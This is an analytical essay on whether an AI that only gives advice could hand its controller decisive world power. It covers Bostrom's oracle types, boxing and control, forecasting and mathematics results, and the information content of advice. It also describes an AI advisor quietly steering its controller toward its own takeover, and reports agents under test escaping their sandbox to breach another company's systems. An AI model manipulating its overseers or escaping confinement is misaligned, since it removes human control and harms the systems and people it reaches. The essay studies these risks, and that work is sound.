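# Whether an AI That Only Gives Advice Could Give Its Controller a Decisive Strategic Advantage

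## What advisory AI and decisive strategic advantage mean, and how the argument runs

An advisory AI is an artificial intelligence whose only output is information for people. It sends no orders to machines, spends no money and runs no laboratory. It affects the world outside its computer only when a person acts on its output. The idea appeals to people who worry about losing control of AI, because a system that can't act seems easier to control. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, starts from the observation that question-answering systems look more benign than systems that grant wishes or pursue their own aims, then casts doubt on it. Advisory systems are also a current proposal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* examines whether a "Scientist AI" could offer a safer path than agents, which are AIs that take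 actions in pursuit of a goal without a person approving each one.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence* (the word means an intellect far beyond any human's), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that an AI that only answers questions could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage. This means a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. The operator, or controller, is the person, company or state that decides which questions the AI gets and who sees the answers. The danger is what the operator could do to other people, and it remains even if the AI works perfectly and nobody loses control of it.

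### Four types of AI and one remark

Bostrom sorts possible superintelligent systems into four types. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world in pursuit of broad and possibly very long-range aims. A tool is software that, like a spreadsheet, is not designed to pursue goals.

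He uses the names only as labels, and the types overlap. *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's guide to the chapter for an online reading group, distinguishes how far an AI acts on a set of preferences from how much people direct what it does. A tool usually has few preferences and a lot of human direction, but Grace can imagine one that runs unsupervised, such as a program that turns scientific papers into accurate popular books. An oracle could be a very clever tool or an agent that people have confined to answering questions. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, classifies oracles as a kind of genie.

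Bostrom makes the remark about power while discussing how to stop an oracle from misleading its users. He observes that an oracle that works exactly as intended would still be "a source of immense power", which its operator might hold illegitimately or use badly. He repeats the point in his table comparing the four types, and gives genies the identical entry. This risk from the operator stops him from concluding that an oracle is the safest type to build, though it looks that way on other grounds because its makers can box it, which means cutting it off from the world except for a narrow channel. A sovereign might even be safer in this respect, since its makers could design it to favour nobody.

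Bostrom gives almost no argument there; he calls the danger "obvious" and moves on. Two other passages in the book offer some support. In an earlier chapter, he writes that a project controlling the world's first superintelligence would probably have a decisive strategic advantage, and that a superintelligence needs so little physical means of acting that "an ordinary screen" would do, provided a human accomplice is reading it. But the superintelligence in that passage is an agent with its own plans, and Bostrom is describing what it could do without intelligent opposition, whereas an oracle's controller faces plenty of opposition. His argument that an oracle can stand in for a genie, in the other passage, gives stronger support. What either passage supports depends on how much power "decisive" means.

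### How large an advantage has to be to be decisive

The definition requires the ability to dominate the world completely, so a state that has this ability but chooses not to use it still has a decisive strategic advantage. Such a state could set up what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton might be a tyranny, a democracy, or just a set of global norms strong enough to enforce themselves.

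Bostrom's historical test case is the American nuclear monopoly. The United States had the atomic bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union had it in 1949, a gap he puts at 49 months. He suggests that the Americans perhaps held a decisive military lead in those years, or could have built one. The brutal way to use it would have been to build up the arsenal, threaten a first strike on the industry of any country that started a nuclear programme, and carry out the threat if necessary. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both advocated something like this. The gentler way was to trade the monopoly for a strong international authority. The United States tried a version of this in 1946 with the Baruch plan, which would have put uranium mining and nuclear technology under a United Nations agency and removed the great powers' vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin refused because he saw that the other side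 could easily outvote him.

When Katja Grace's reading group discussed the chapter in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), participants disagreed about whether the US nuclear monopoly was decisive. Joshua Fox argued that it may have been, because the United States could have hit Soviet cities with its first few bombs and built more while the Soviet Union was still off balance. Another participant replied that the Soviet Union had lost much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and had recovered. On this view, losing a few more cities, if the bombers got through at all, would not have crippled it and might have sent its army across the rest of Europe. The second view seems better for the early years, when the arsenal was small. Grace added that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group would have found the same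 route much harder.

Bostrom imagines a nation that can disarm all the others at the press of a button, with nobody hurt and almost nothing damaged. That advantage would clearly be decisive. The monopoly offered a lower chance of winning, and using it would have caused harm that Bostrom calls almost unthinkably large in moral, economic and human terms. His definition mentions neither the chance of winning nor the harm, but it is hard to apply without them. A sensible reading is that an advantage is decisive when its holder could expect to prevail over all rivals together, at a level of harm the holder could bear.

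An economic advantage can also be large without being decisive. An AI could make its controller richer than anyone in history and still leave the controller well short of world domination. Katja Grace's readers discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One reader thought this estimate was too high, since the team wouldn't need to outproduce everyone if it could get control of the right part of the world, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that even a 10,000-fold rise would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that after a 1,000-fold rise it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He added that seizing things instead of producing them works only if the team is better at theft than everyone else, and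 that other people guard armies closely.

### What counts as advice

The definition of advisory AI depends on what the system outputs and where that output goes, not on what happens inside. *Superintelligence 15* quotes at length an old argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that even an oracle, which only answers questions, needs goals to direct its thinking, because it must decide which knowledge to acquire and which of an enormous number of possible answers to give. Telling someone the time doesn't feel like pursuing a goal only because we don't see the work that made the answer possible. Yudkowsky may well be right, but a system with goals is still advisory as long as people do all the acting. Whether its goals influence its advice is a separate question.

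Five cases test the definition.

A factual answer is the plainest kind of advice. For example, an engineer asks which of two alloys will crack first in a reactor, and the AI names one. The answer changes what the engineer believes, and the engineer then modifies the reactor.

A weapon blueprint is advice too, even if the AI did nearly all the design work and the builders barely understand what they are building. The definition doesn't limit how dangerous the content may be. Bostrom thinks people lose little by asking for blueprints instead of giving the machine manipulators of its own, since they can inspect the design and then build the same thing themselves.

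When the controller runs a program written by the AI, whether the system still counts as advisory depends on what the program does. If it solves an equation and prints a number for the engineers, running it is like using a lathe built to the AI's design, and the system stays advisory. If the program chooses its own actions, such as trading shares, breaking into networks or hiring people, the controller has used an advisor to obtain an agent. A person started the program, but no person decides what it does afterwards. Any power the controller gains this way is real, but it comes from the agent, so it can't count as evidence of what advice alone achieves.

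*Orders that people follow line by line.* Suppose a general reads out the AI's orders word for word and the officers obey. Strictly, the AI is still only advising, because a person makes every change. But this is also the extreme case of delegation, which means letting the better-informed party decide and includes following its advice without judging it. The humans keep only the ability to stop. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades AI agents by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. On this scale, the general is an approver, but one who approves every order.

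In the same essay, Feng and colleagues treat autonomy, the extent to which a system is meant to run without its user, as a design choice separate from the system's capability. They also distinguish it from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A program whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, yet it may run all day in the background without supervision. Similarly, an AI that worked alone on one question for a month might still be advisory if all it delivered was a page of text.

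*Answers that go into a machine and that nobody reads* fail the test, because an answer that goes straight into a trading system or a missile battery is a command. Bostrom notes in an endnote that ordinary nuclear early-warning software could be an existential threat if it were connected to warheads, or to officers with the authority to launch them. The two connections differ because an officer can judge whether a warning is real. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet warning system reported an American missile strike. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a false alarm, although procedure left him little room for judgment. If the same software had been wired to the missiles, nobody could have made that judgment.

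A chatbot with live web search is not quite an advisory AI. Feng and colleagues count fetching information from a website as an action, and on a strict reading they are right, because a search query goes to a server and not to a person. The chatbot would qualify if it worked only from a preloaded body of information, such as a stored snapshot of the internet, which is one of the restrictions Bostrom considers for an oracle.

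### An oracle can stand in for a genie

Bostrom's best support for his remark is that each type can imitate the others. A genie that is only ever commanded to answer questions is in effect an oracle. A sovereign whose final goal is to obey the spirit of the commands people would have given a genie will behave like one. A user can also ask an oracle for the easiest way to get something done and receive step-by-step instructions, or even the source code of a genie. The user could still get the code if the oracle answered only yes or no. In an endnote, Bostrom imagines repeatedly asking it whether the next binary digit of a genie's code is a zero. A one-megabyte program has about eight million such digits, so at one question a second the controller would have all of it in roughly three months. He concludes that the types could ultimately achieve the same things but allow different safety precautions.

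"Advisory" describes how people use a system as much as what the system is. The same model is an advisor when someone reads its output, and part of an agent when someone connects that output to a browser and a bank account. The controller can make that connection whenever waiting for people to act on the advice becomes inconvenient.

This argument shows less about power than it seems to, because it concerns what a system could ultimately achieve, given enough time and no interference. A decisive advantage is a lead over other people who are also making progress, so delay matters. Bostrom assumes that the human middleman makes little difference, and that the types would differ only slightly in speed and convenience. *Superintelligence 15* leaves the size of the delay more open. If people only had to check in with the AI once a day, they might hardly slow it down, but if they had to understand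 each decision before it went ahead, everything could become very slow.

If an oracle confers world domination only because its controller can obtain a genie from it, as in the imitation argument, then the domination comes from the genie, and the advice is just the way of acquiring it. That would be a good reason not to feel safe around oracles. But Bostrom's remark seems to make the more interesting claim that answers would be enough, with people and ordinary machines doing the rest.

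### Whose planning, and whose power

On a common account, catastrophic AI risk requires a single machine with three properties. It has advanced capability, meaning that it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. It makes and executes plans. It also has strategic awareness, meaning that it accurately models what gaining and keeping power would bring. According to a 2025 argument, only the capability has to be in the machine. Planning and strategic awareness must be present somewhere in the combined system of human and AI, but the human can supply them.

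The argument reworks a thought experiment in which a superintelligent paperclip maker concludes that it should turn all available matter, including people, into paperclips. In the new version, the machine is superb at its task but has no strategy. An ambitious human writes the plans, steers the machine when judgement is needed, hides the operation and then scales it up. Everyone else permanently loses power. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, is a modest precedent. The worm had no agency, and people supplied the intelligence, coordination and years of planning.

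One can object that this only moves the agency to a different place. The human and the machine together still have all three properties, so the original account stands. One can reply that this is true but the place matters. Laws and access controls can restrain a person, while a dangerous goal inside a machine is a technical problem. People also leave traces when they communicate with the machine they direct. And a person can direct only so many systems at once, a limit that a fully autonomous AI would not have. This reply seems right as far as it goes, although the last point is also a concession, because limited attention is a handicap for the would-be ruler.

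The argument only partly answers the question about advice. If it is sound, a controller could gain power by using an AI that does not want power or even understand it. But the AI in the argument does more than advise. In the main illustration, an intelligence agency's AI infiltrates foreign government systems and manipulates what people see, while humans decide when to strike and when to hide. With an advisory AI, these roles are nearly reversed, since the AI supplies the knowledge and often the plan, and people act on it. The argument also assumes that the human succeeds, which is the point in dispute. Finally, one of its reasons for alarm counts against a lasting advantage. Anyone who obtains such a system can copy it at almost no cost, which is bad for the world but also bad for a controller who hopes to be the only one who has it.

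The controller's power over everyone else is distinct from the AI's power over the controller. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* briefly acknowledges that owners could use an oracle selfishly or destructively, then turns to whether the oracle itself is dangerous. Bostrom's remark concerns the owners. Yudkowsky shares that concern in *Dreams of Friendliness*, where he takes little comfort in the thought of people wielding powers that no human could have invented "in the service of merely human strategies".

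If the AI uses its influence over its user to steer the advantage, that advantage does not belong to the controller. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting under Katja Grace's post, imagined an AI takeover that looked like a war between human factions. The AI serves one faction as a "strategic advisor" and is somehow in charge when the war ends. For most of the war, this would look much the same to the losing side as the faction winning control for itself.

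The controller of an advisory AI is whoever chooses the questions and sees the answers. The engineers who built it may do neither. Similarly, the Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but as Bostrom notes, its scientists worked under the US military, which answered to the government and ultimately to the voters. Bostrom thinks the rules about who can question an AI and see its answers could matter a great deal. He also warns that making an oracle obey only a designated authority offers no protection if someone corrupts or blackmails that authority. The controller might even be a few people inside a state, which is the fear behind the idea of AI-enabled coups.

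### The argument in six premises

Bostrom never lays his claim out as an argument. Set out in full, it needs six premises.

1. The advisor knows far more than people do, in many fields, without acting in the world.
2. Enough of this knowledge fits through the advice channel.
3. The controller can tell good advice from bad.
4. People and existing machines can carry the advice out in time.
5. Rivals can neither match the result nor counter it.
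6. The controller, and not the advisor, directs the power that results.

If all six hold, the controller has a decisive strategic advantage and owes it to advice. Several of them contain terms that need fixing.

The knowledge advantage in premise 1 means knowing useful things that rivals do not know and cannot soon find out. The premise includes "in many fields" because narrow knowledge may bring very little power. Arbital gives the example of a system that can safely report whether a theorem has a proof in set theory, and adds that nobody knows how to save the world with it. Bostrom allows for an exception, a specialised engineering AI that designs molecular machines so well that one field is enough. But he doubts that it could stay specialised, because it would have to interpret requests, foresee how its designs behave outside the computer and deal with unanticipated faults.

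The advice channel in premise 2 is the whole path from the AI's knowledge to a human decision, including the question, the answer, and how the person understands and uses the answer. A fast connection and a large screen don't help a controller who can't understand the answer or didn't think to ask the question.

Premise 3 is easiest to satisfy when people or simple machines can check an answer without trusting its source, even if the answer was hard to find. A mathematical proof is the standard example, since discovering it may take more insight than any human has, but a mechanical procedure can verify it. When answers can't be checked, the controller can still delegate, but must then rely on the advisor being both competent and honest instead of on premise 3.

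In premise 4, "existing machines" means factories, laboratories and ordinary software, but not any new agent that the advisor designs. "In time" means before rivals catch up or step in, so the premise has no fixed deadline. A plan that takes ten years may be fast enough against rivals who suspect nothing.

Premise 5 turns a large advantage into a decisive one. It is most likely to hold when one controller has exclusive access to an AI far better than any its rivals can use. Bostrom shows how a short lead could produce this. Suppose an AI takes nine months to grow from human level to the point where it drives most of its own improvement, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. A project six months ahead would then have a strongly superintelligent AI three months before its nearest rival's AI was driving most of its own improvement. But exclusive access only means that rivals cannot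 match the controller's AI. They may still ally against the controller, steal the system or bomb the building that houses it.

Premise 6 rules out a possibility that the first five leave open, which is that the AI advisor gains the decisive strategic advantage itself and uses its controller as an instrument. In that case, Bostrom's remark would be wrong about who gains the advantage.

The claim is only that an oracle *could* confer such an advantage, so the premises need to hold together only in some realistic set of circumstances. Even that is demanding, because if each of the six premises has a 90 percent probability given the earlier ones, the probability that all of them hold is 53 percent. At 80 percent each, it is 26 percent. Satisfying one premise can also make another harder to satisfy. Longer explanations help the controller judge the advice, but they take more time and use more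 of the channel. Bringing in thousands of engineers speeds up the work, but a rival could bribe any of them. Narrow questions with one-word answers give a scheming advisor fewer ways to manipulate the controller, but they also convey less of what it knows.

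## How much an advisor can know without acting in the world

The first premise requires an AI that knows far more than people do in many fields without ever acting outside its computer. This is more plausible in some fields than in others, because they gain knowledge in different ways. A mathematician can settle a question by thought alone, while a biologist has to grow the cells and see what happens. Someone forecasting a war needs facts that other people are hiding, and even with those facts the outcome may be impossible to predict.

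### Mathematics and software

Mathematics is the best case for the premise. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out smoothly could reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The solution shows that it can. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents working at once found an example 88 hours after the first agents started. The example is a vortex that tightens and speeds up under a smooth outside force. A second model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Executives put the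 cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

OpenAI's staff did play a part. They chose the problem and assigned some groups of agents to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to find a counterexample. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other prize problems and showed them that solution. They also used software to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. They directed the work roughly as the head of a laboratory would, but nobody had to run an experiment.

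In October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts from an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems the model had attempted. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent 2026) reported that most of these results came from one prompt to one agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000. By its count, OpenAI presents 63 percent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 percent. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and had to repair fourteen others.

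The model made progress on about 9 percent of the problems and fully solved about 6 percent. These results are impressive, but a controller who needs the answer to one particular hard question would probably be disappointed. The model would be much more useful to someone who can benefit from whichever problems it happens to solve, and they would get those solutions cheaply.

A knowledge advantage also has to be useful. One of the October papers restricts where the Riemann zeta function can equal zero, which limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. Leech and colleagues call its significance unprecedented and its practical value "none". The result removes the need for randomness in some algorithms, but the randomized versions are already fast. The Navier–Stokes proof won't change how anyone designs an aircraft either, because real fluids can't move infinitely fast. Some mathematics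 gives power, most obviously the kind that breaks codes. But an AI could be far ahead of every living mathematician and still know little that would help anyone rule the world.

Finding flaws in software is like doing mathematics, because a program is a text and most of what it can do follows from the text. An AI with a copy of a program can run it millions of times, find an input that breaks it and describe the flaw, without touching anyone else's machine. It can't do this without a copy, and the software in a rival's missiles is presumably secret. But the flaws it does find are useful in a way that results about the zeta function aren't, since one flaw may give access to every computer that runs the program.

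### Autonomy inside the computer and action outside it

The Navier–Stokes agents had features of both agents and advisors. They ran code and sent each other 2.7 million messages over more than three days without a person approving each step, so they were agents in the ordinary sense. But their only output was a proof, and anyone who saw only that output would have called the whole system an advisory AI. They also read from a stored copy of the internet, much like the snapshot that Bostrom would allow an oracle.

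How much an AI does on its own inside its computer can therefore differ from how much it does on its own outside. A simple program that buys shares whenever the price falls below a fixed level does almost nothing inside but acts freely outside, while the Navier–Stokes system did a lot on its own inside and almost nothing outside. Premise 1 needs only autonomy inside the computer. An oracle could do the work of an entire research institute and still only publish its results, so an AI that merely answers questions need not be too passive to discover much.

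This arrangement depends on the AI staying confined, because an AI that gets out and acts is no longer an advisor. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke out of their isolated environment and breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). An advisor that excels at finding software flaws will also be good at finding flaws in whatever confines it.

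### Fields that need experiments

An advisor can work out less by thought alone in biology, materials and weapons engineering, though how much less varies among the three. Physicists know the laws that govern a new alloy, so simulation can replace a good deal of testing where the calculations are manageable. Living things are much harder to predict, and the published measurements of them have large gaps. Weapons fall somewhere in between. Manhattan Project scientists understood their uranium bomb well enough that the United States dropped it on Hiroshima without a full test. They didn't trust the plutonium design, which had to crush a metal sphere almost perfectly evenly, until they had exploded one in New Mexico. Later American designers could rely on simulation partly because about a thousand test explosions had supplied the data.

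In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue for an AI that does science without agency. Their Scientist AI has two parts: a world model that generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine that answers questions with probabilities. They train it to explain events, not to bring them about. They claim it could form hypotheses, design good experiments to test them, and model agents such as humans without being an agent itself.

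Much of designing an experiment is calculation. Suppose two theories of why an alloy cracks seem equally likely. A test that is equally likely to succeed under either theory can't help decide between them. If success is 90 percent likely under the first theory and 10 percent likely under the second, one success raises the first theory's probability from 50 percent to 90 percent, and three successes in a row raise it to 99.9 percent. An AI that can state what each theory predicts can search for the test for which the predictions differ most, and a laboratory can then run it.

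Somebody else has to run the advisor's experiments, and this limits what it can know. Bengio and colleagues grant that extra computing power only brings the AI's probabilities closer to the right ones for the data it has. Removing the remaining uncertainty takes more or better data. If all existing measurements fit two theories equally well, even a perfect reasoner will give each a probability of 50%.

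An advisor in these fields can therefore reduce the number of experiments needed, but some are still necessary. Suppose a weapons programme would normally need 40 rounds of testing at two weeks a round. If better choices cut this to ten rounds, the programme would take 20 weeks instead of 80, which might be a decisive saving, but it couldn't go faster unless the AI also devised a quicker test. The time saved in practice would depend on how much undiscovered knowledge existing data contains, which nobody knows. A state that could give the advisor decades of secret test records would start well ahead of a company without them.

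Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* argues that understanding without goals is impossible, because even an oracle needs goals to direct its thinking. He allows that people may quibble about the word "goals", but he thinks something very powerful has to steer the search. The objection is stronger when the AI chooses experiments. An AI that picks next week's most informative test is also picking what people will do next week, and if it values only information, it may pick a dangerous test.

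To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues would fix the training objective so that it doesn't depend on the AI's interactions with the real world. They would also have the AI make its predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence, so that it would gain nothing by steering events. This answers part of the objection, because an AI can search powerfully for accurate answers without seeking influence. But Yudkowsky, who never says that an oracle is impossible, argues that giving an AI a goal this restricted, in a form that works as its makers intended, is a hard problem in its own right, and a research plan can't show that anyone has solved it.

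Yudkowsky seems right about how discoveries have been made so far, since the mathematical results of 2026 came from systems that pursue goals inside their computers. This doesn't weaken premise 1, because a goal-directed searcher may well know more than a Scientist AI would. Its goals cause problems for the later premises, which concern whether the controller should believe it and who ends up with the power.

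A Scientist AI that worked perfectly would not remove the danger Bostrom had in mind. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user might ask it how to build a dangerous new weapon, carry out the first step, report what happened and ask for the next. They regard this as turning the AI into an agent. But if a person performs every step, the AI is only advising, and the person still gets the weapon.

### Forecasts of politics and war

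A ruler also wants to know what other people will do. Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that superior intelligence soon stops helping with such predictions. Small unknowns add up the further ahead anyone looks, until even a brilliant forecaster can't beat a simple rule of thumb, such as assuming that things will go as they usually do. They compare this to weather forecasting, where the most demanding computer simulations outperform simpler methods for forecasts of days to weeks ahead, but not beyond that.

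Barak and Edelman infer that AI will be most valuable for work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software, and least valuable for setting a strategy whose results take years to appear. On this view, an AI would be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive. They were answering the fear that an AI would seize power for itself, and they deliberately set aside what people might do with one. But the argument applies just as well to a ruler's advisor, because if nobody can predict events five years ahead, a superhuman strategist can't either.

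As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests, sorted by later occupation. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, economists 1.0, and lawyers and judges 0.9. Members of parliament scored 0.7 and mayors 0.6. The heads of firms with 250 or more employees scored 0.85, although they earned about three times as much as the doctors. If leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, Barak and Edelman reason, leaders would come from the top one in a thousand, about three standard deviations above average.

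These data can show little more than that Swedish voters and company boards don't choose leaders by test score alone. The army marks the test on a nine-point scale with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2, so a perfect score is only about two standard deviations above average, and no occupation's average could have reached three. The averages also reflect who gets a job, not how well they do it, and medical schools, unlike voters, select for grades. Among the chief executives, scores rise with the size of the firm, from 0.4 standard deviations above average in firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.6 in medium-sized firms and 0.85 in the largest. If running a bigger firm means planning further ahead and for more people, this is the opposite of what the argument predicts.

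The Swedish data are also hard to apply to advice because a mayor of modest ability can hire an economist. The data are consistent with intelligence mattering a great deal to strategy and leaders getting it from their staff, an arrangement that an advisory AI would improve.

The argument from chaos doesn't need the Swedish data, though, and is much stronger without them. It mainly leaves open how far ahead anyone can forecast, and whether skill can extend that horizon. Skill clearly extends it somewhat. In 2015 Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters, the best human forecasters, could judge events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could judge events 60 days ahead (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). That is five times as far with an ordinary human brain, but still less than a year.

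AI caught up with the best human forecasters during 2026. In February Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably closed the gap on the institute's own benchmark. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI now equals or beats the best humans on standard forecasting questions.

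Good Judgment, which sells the services of superforecasters and so has an interest in the matter, disputes the July result. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the Institute compared improving AI systems with a human baseline from a single exercise in 2024. Its earlier critique, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, says that the questions with known outcomes were mostly those with the shortest horizons. The first objection matters less after the Metaculus Cup, in which people and AIs competed live, but the second still matters because Barak and Edelman would expect AI to do well over short horizons.

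Parity with the best humans falls far short of the large lead that premise 1 requires, and some people doubt that a large lead is possible. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams and had simple software. Machines can far surpass people at chess because the human brain is what limits human players, but forecasting is limited largely by the randomness of the world, which is the same for everyone.

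The results so far fit this prediction, though they can't confirm it. In the Metaculus Cup, humans still took third and fourth place. Stronger evidence comes from Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst who examined the ForecastBench questions that have a prediction market price. By 11 August the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, human and artificial. Among those with enough resolved questions to judge, 442 did worse than repeating the price, and none reliably did better once Dominus allowed for the number of forecasters tested. That looks like a limit on how well anyone can forecast, since a cleverer forecaster could add little if the price already contains nearly everything that anyone can know about an event.

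Some people with AI forecasters are still making money in such markets. A developer at the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and a rival company, FutureSearch, gained 6 percent on $100,000 between June and September. The developer's return is the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, so luck must account for some of it. But traders, unlike benchmark entrants, can also ignore every question on which the price seems right. A would-be ruler can likewise choose, to some extent, which ventures to start, so an advisor that is only occasionally wiser than everyone else could still be valuable to a ruler who can wait for those occasions.

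A ruler, however, mostly needs forecasts of a kind that AI has not yet mastered. "Will they back down if we blockade the port?" is a conditional question, and when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts interviewed in that paper thought that AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions. They are now using a strategy game to study whether AI can tell what causes what, because in a game, unlike in history, they can go back, change one decision and play on. Forecasts over decades are even harder to test because the outcomes take so long to arrive. And in war, the enemy hides its plans and may change them if it suspects that someone has guessed them.

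Forecasters have also underestimated progress in AI itself. In the summer of 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. One such miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes forecasters making similar underestimates every year. This should worry a controller whose plan depends on what rivals' AI will be able to do next.

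### Whether engineering would be enough

Even if Barak and Edelman are right about strategy, Bostrom's claim may require only superior engineering. They grant that an AI engineer may well dominate a human engineer, at least one without AI tools. The atomic bomb gave the United States its lead in 1945 because physicists and engineers had made it work, and its design did not depend on predicting what Stalin would do. A controller with much better weapons or hacking tools can make short-term plans and revise them every week.

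Short-horizon work also includes more than it seems to. One reader objected in a comment on the essay that scientists pursue very long-term programmes too, such as a geometry proof that one mathematician outlined and another finished much later. The Navier–Stokes problem had been open for about 90 years, and the agents needed 88 hours. Such problems take people a long time because they are hard, not because of chaos, so a faster and better thinker can solve them far sooner. The same should hold for any engineering problem that people could solve with the data they already have.

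Barak and Edelman would reply that everyone else will have AI engineers too. They expect a world with plenty of conflict in which all sides use advanced technology and no single system dominates. That may be right, but it would not apply to a controller with exclusive access to the technology. The American nuclear monopoly also suggests a limit to what engineering can do for its owner. The United States needed physics to build the bomb, but to decide how to use its lead it also had to judge how the Soviet Union would respond. The monopoly ended in 1949 without producing either an American empire or the international authority proposed in the Baruch plan.

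## How much information the advice has to carry

A controller benefits from an advisor's knowledge only when that knowledge informs a decision. Premise 2 requires that the advisor conveys enough of what it knows. A very short message can do this, even if working it out took a great deal of knowledge. For example, a spy may spend a year finding out which of two roads is mined and then report the answer in one word.

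The unit of information is the bit, which is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each such answer halves the number of options left, so ten bits are enough to pick one option from 1,024, twenty bits to pick one from about a million, and k bits to pick one from 2^k.

### Choosing one plan out of many

Suppose a controller has a list of N plans and can't tell which are good. The plans' payoffs are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). An advisor that knows every payoff names the best plan. The table shows how much more that plan is expected to yield than one chosen at random.

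| Bits of advice | Plans on the list | Expected payoff of the best plan, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 32 | 2.1 |
| 10 | about 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 20 | about 1,000,000 | 4.9 |
| 30 | about 1,000,000,000 | 6.1 |

Doubling the advice from ten bits to twenty increases the gain over the average payoff by only about half. In a long list of N options, the best payoff is roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average, so the gain grows with the square root of the number of bits. The controller therefore loses fairly little by having a narrow channel.

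The table overstates what an advisor would add, because no real advisor knows every payoff and no real controller chooses at random. If a human staff's estimates have a correlation of 0.5 with the true payoffs, the plan they rank first among 1,000 will be about 1.6 standard deviations above average, half the figure in the table. An advisor whose estimates have a correlation of 0.6 would add only another 0.3 standard deviations. AI has so far only matched the best people at political forecasting, so the improvement might be about that small for plans that depend on such forecasts.

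The table may also understate the advisor's value, because a normal distribution makes extreme payoffs very rare. If the chance that a plan's payoff exceeds x instead falls in proportion to 1/x², the best of a million plans has a payoff about 32 times that of the best of 1,000, and each extra bit multiplies the best payoff by about 1.4. A list of possible weapons projects drawn up in 1939 would have looked more like this, since one item on it was the atomic bomb. So whether a short message could be decisive depends mostly on whether some available plan is far better than all the others, and a longer message won't help if there is no such plan.

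### What a tip is worth to a gambler

In gambling, the relation between information and gain can be exact. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who learns the results of baseball games over a private wire while bookmakers are still taking bets. The teams are equally matched and the bookmakers offer even odds, so each result carries one bit of information. If the wire is never wrong, the gambler stakes everything on each game and doubles the money with every bit.

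Now suppose that the wire is right only 90 percent of the time. Staking everything still gives the highest average winnings, but one wrong tip means ruin, and the chance of surviving 52 bets is 0.4 percent. Kelly's gambler stakes a fixed fraction f of the current capital instead. A win multiplies the capital by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. With a probability q of a correct tip and p of a wrong one, the long-run growth per bet, counted in doublings, is

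G = q log₂(1 + f) + p log₂(1 − f).

This is largest when f = q − p, which here means staking 80 percent. The growth rate is then

G = 1 + p log₂ p + q log₂ q = 0.53.

The same expression gives the information that the wire carries. The gambler has one bit of uncertainty about the result before the tip and 0.47 bits after it, so the tip supplies 0.53 bits. The capital grows by a factor of 2^0.53, or about 1.45, with each bet.

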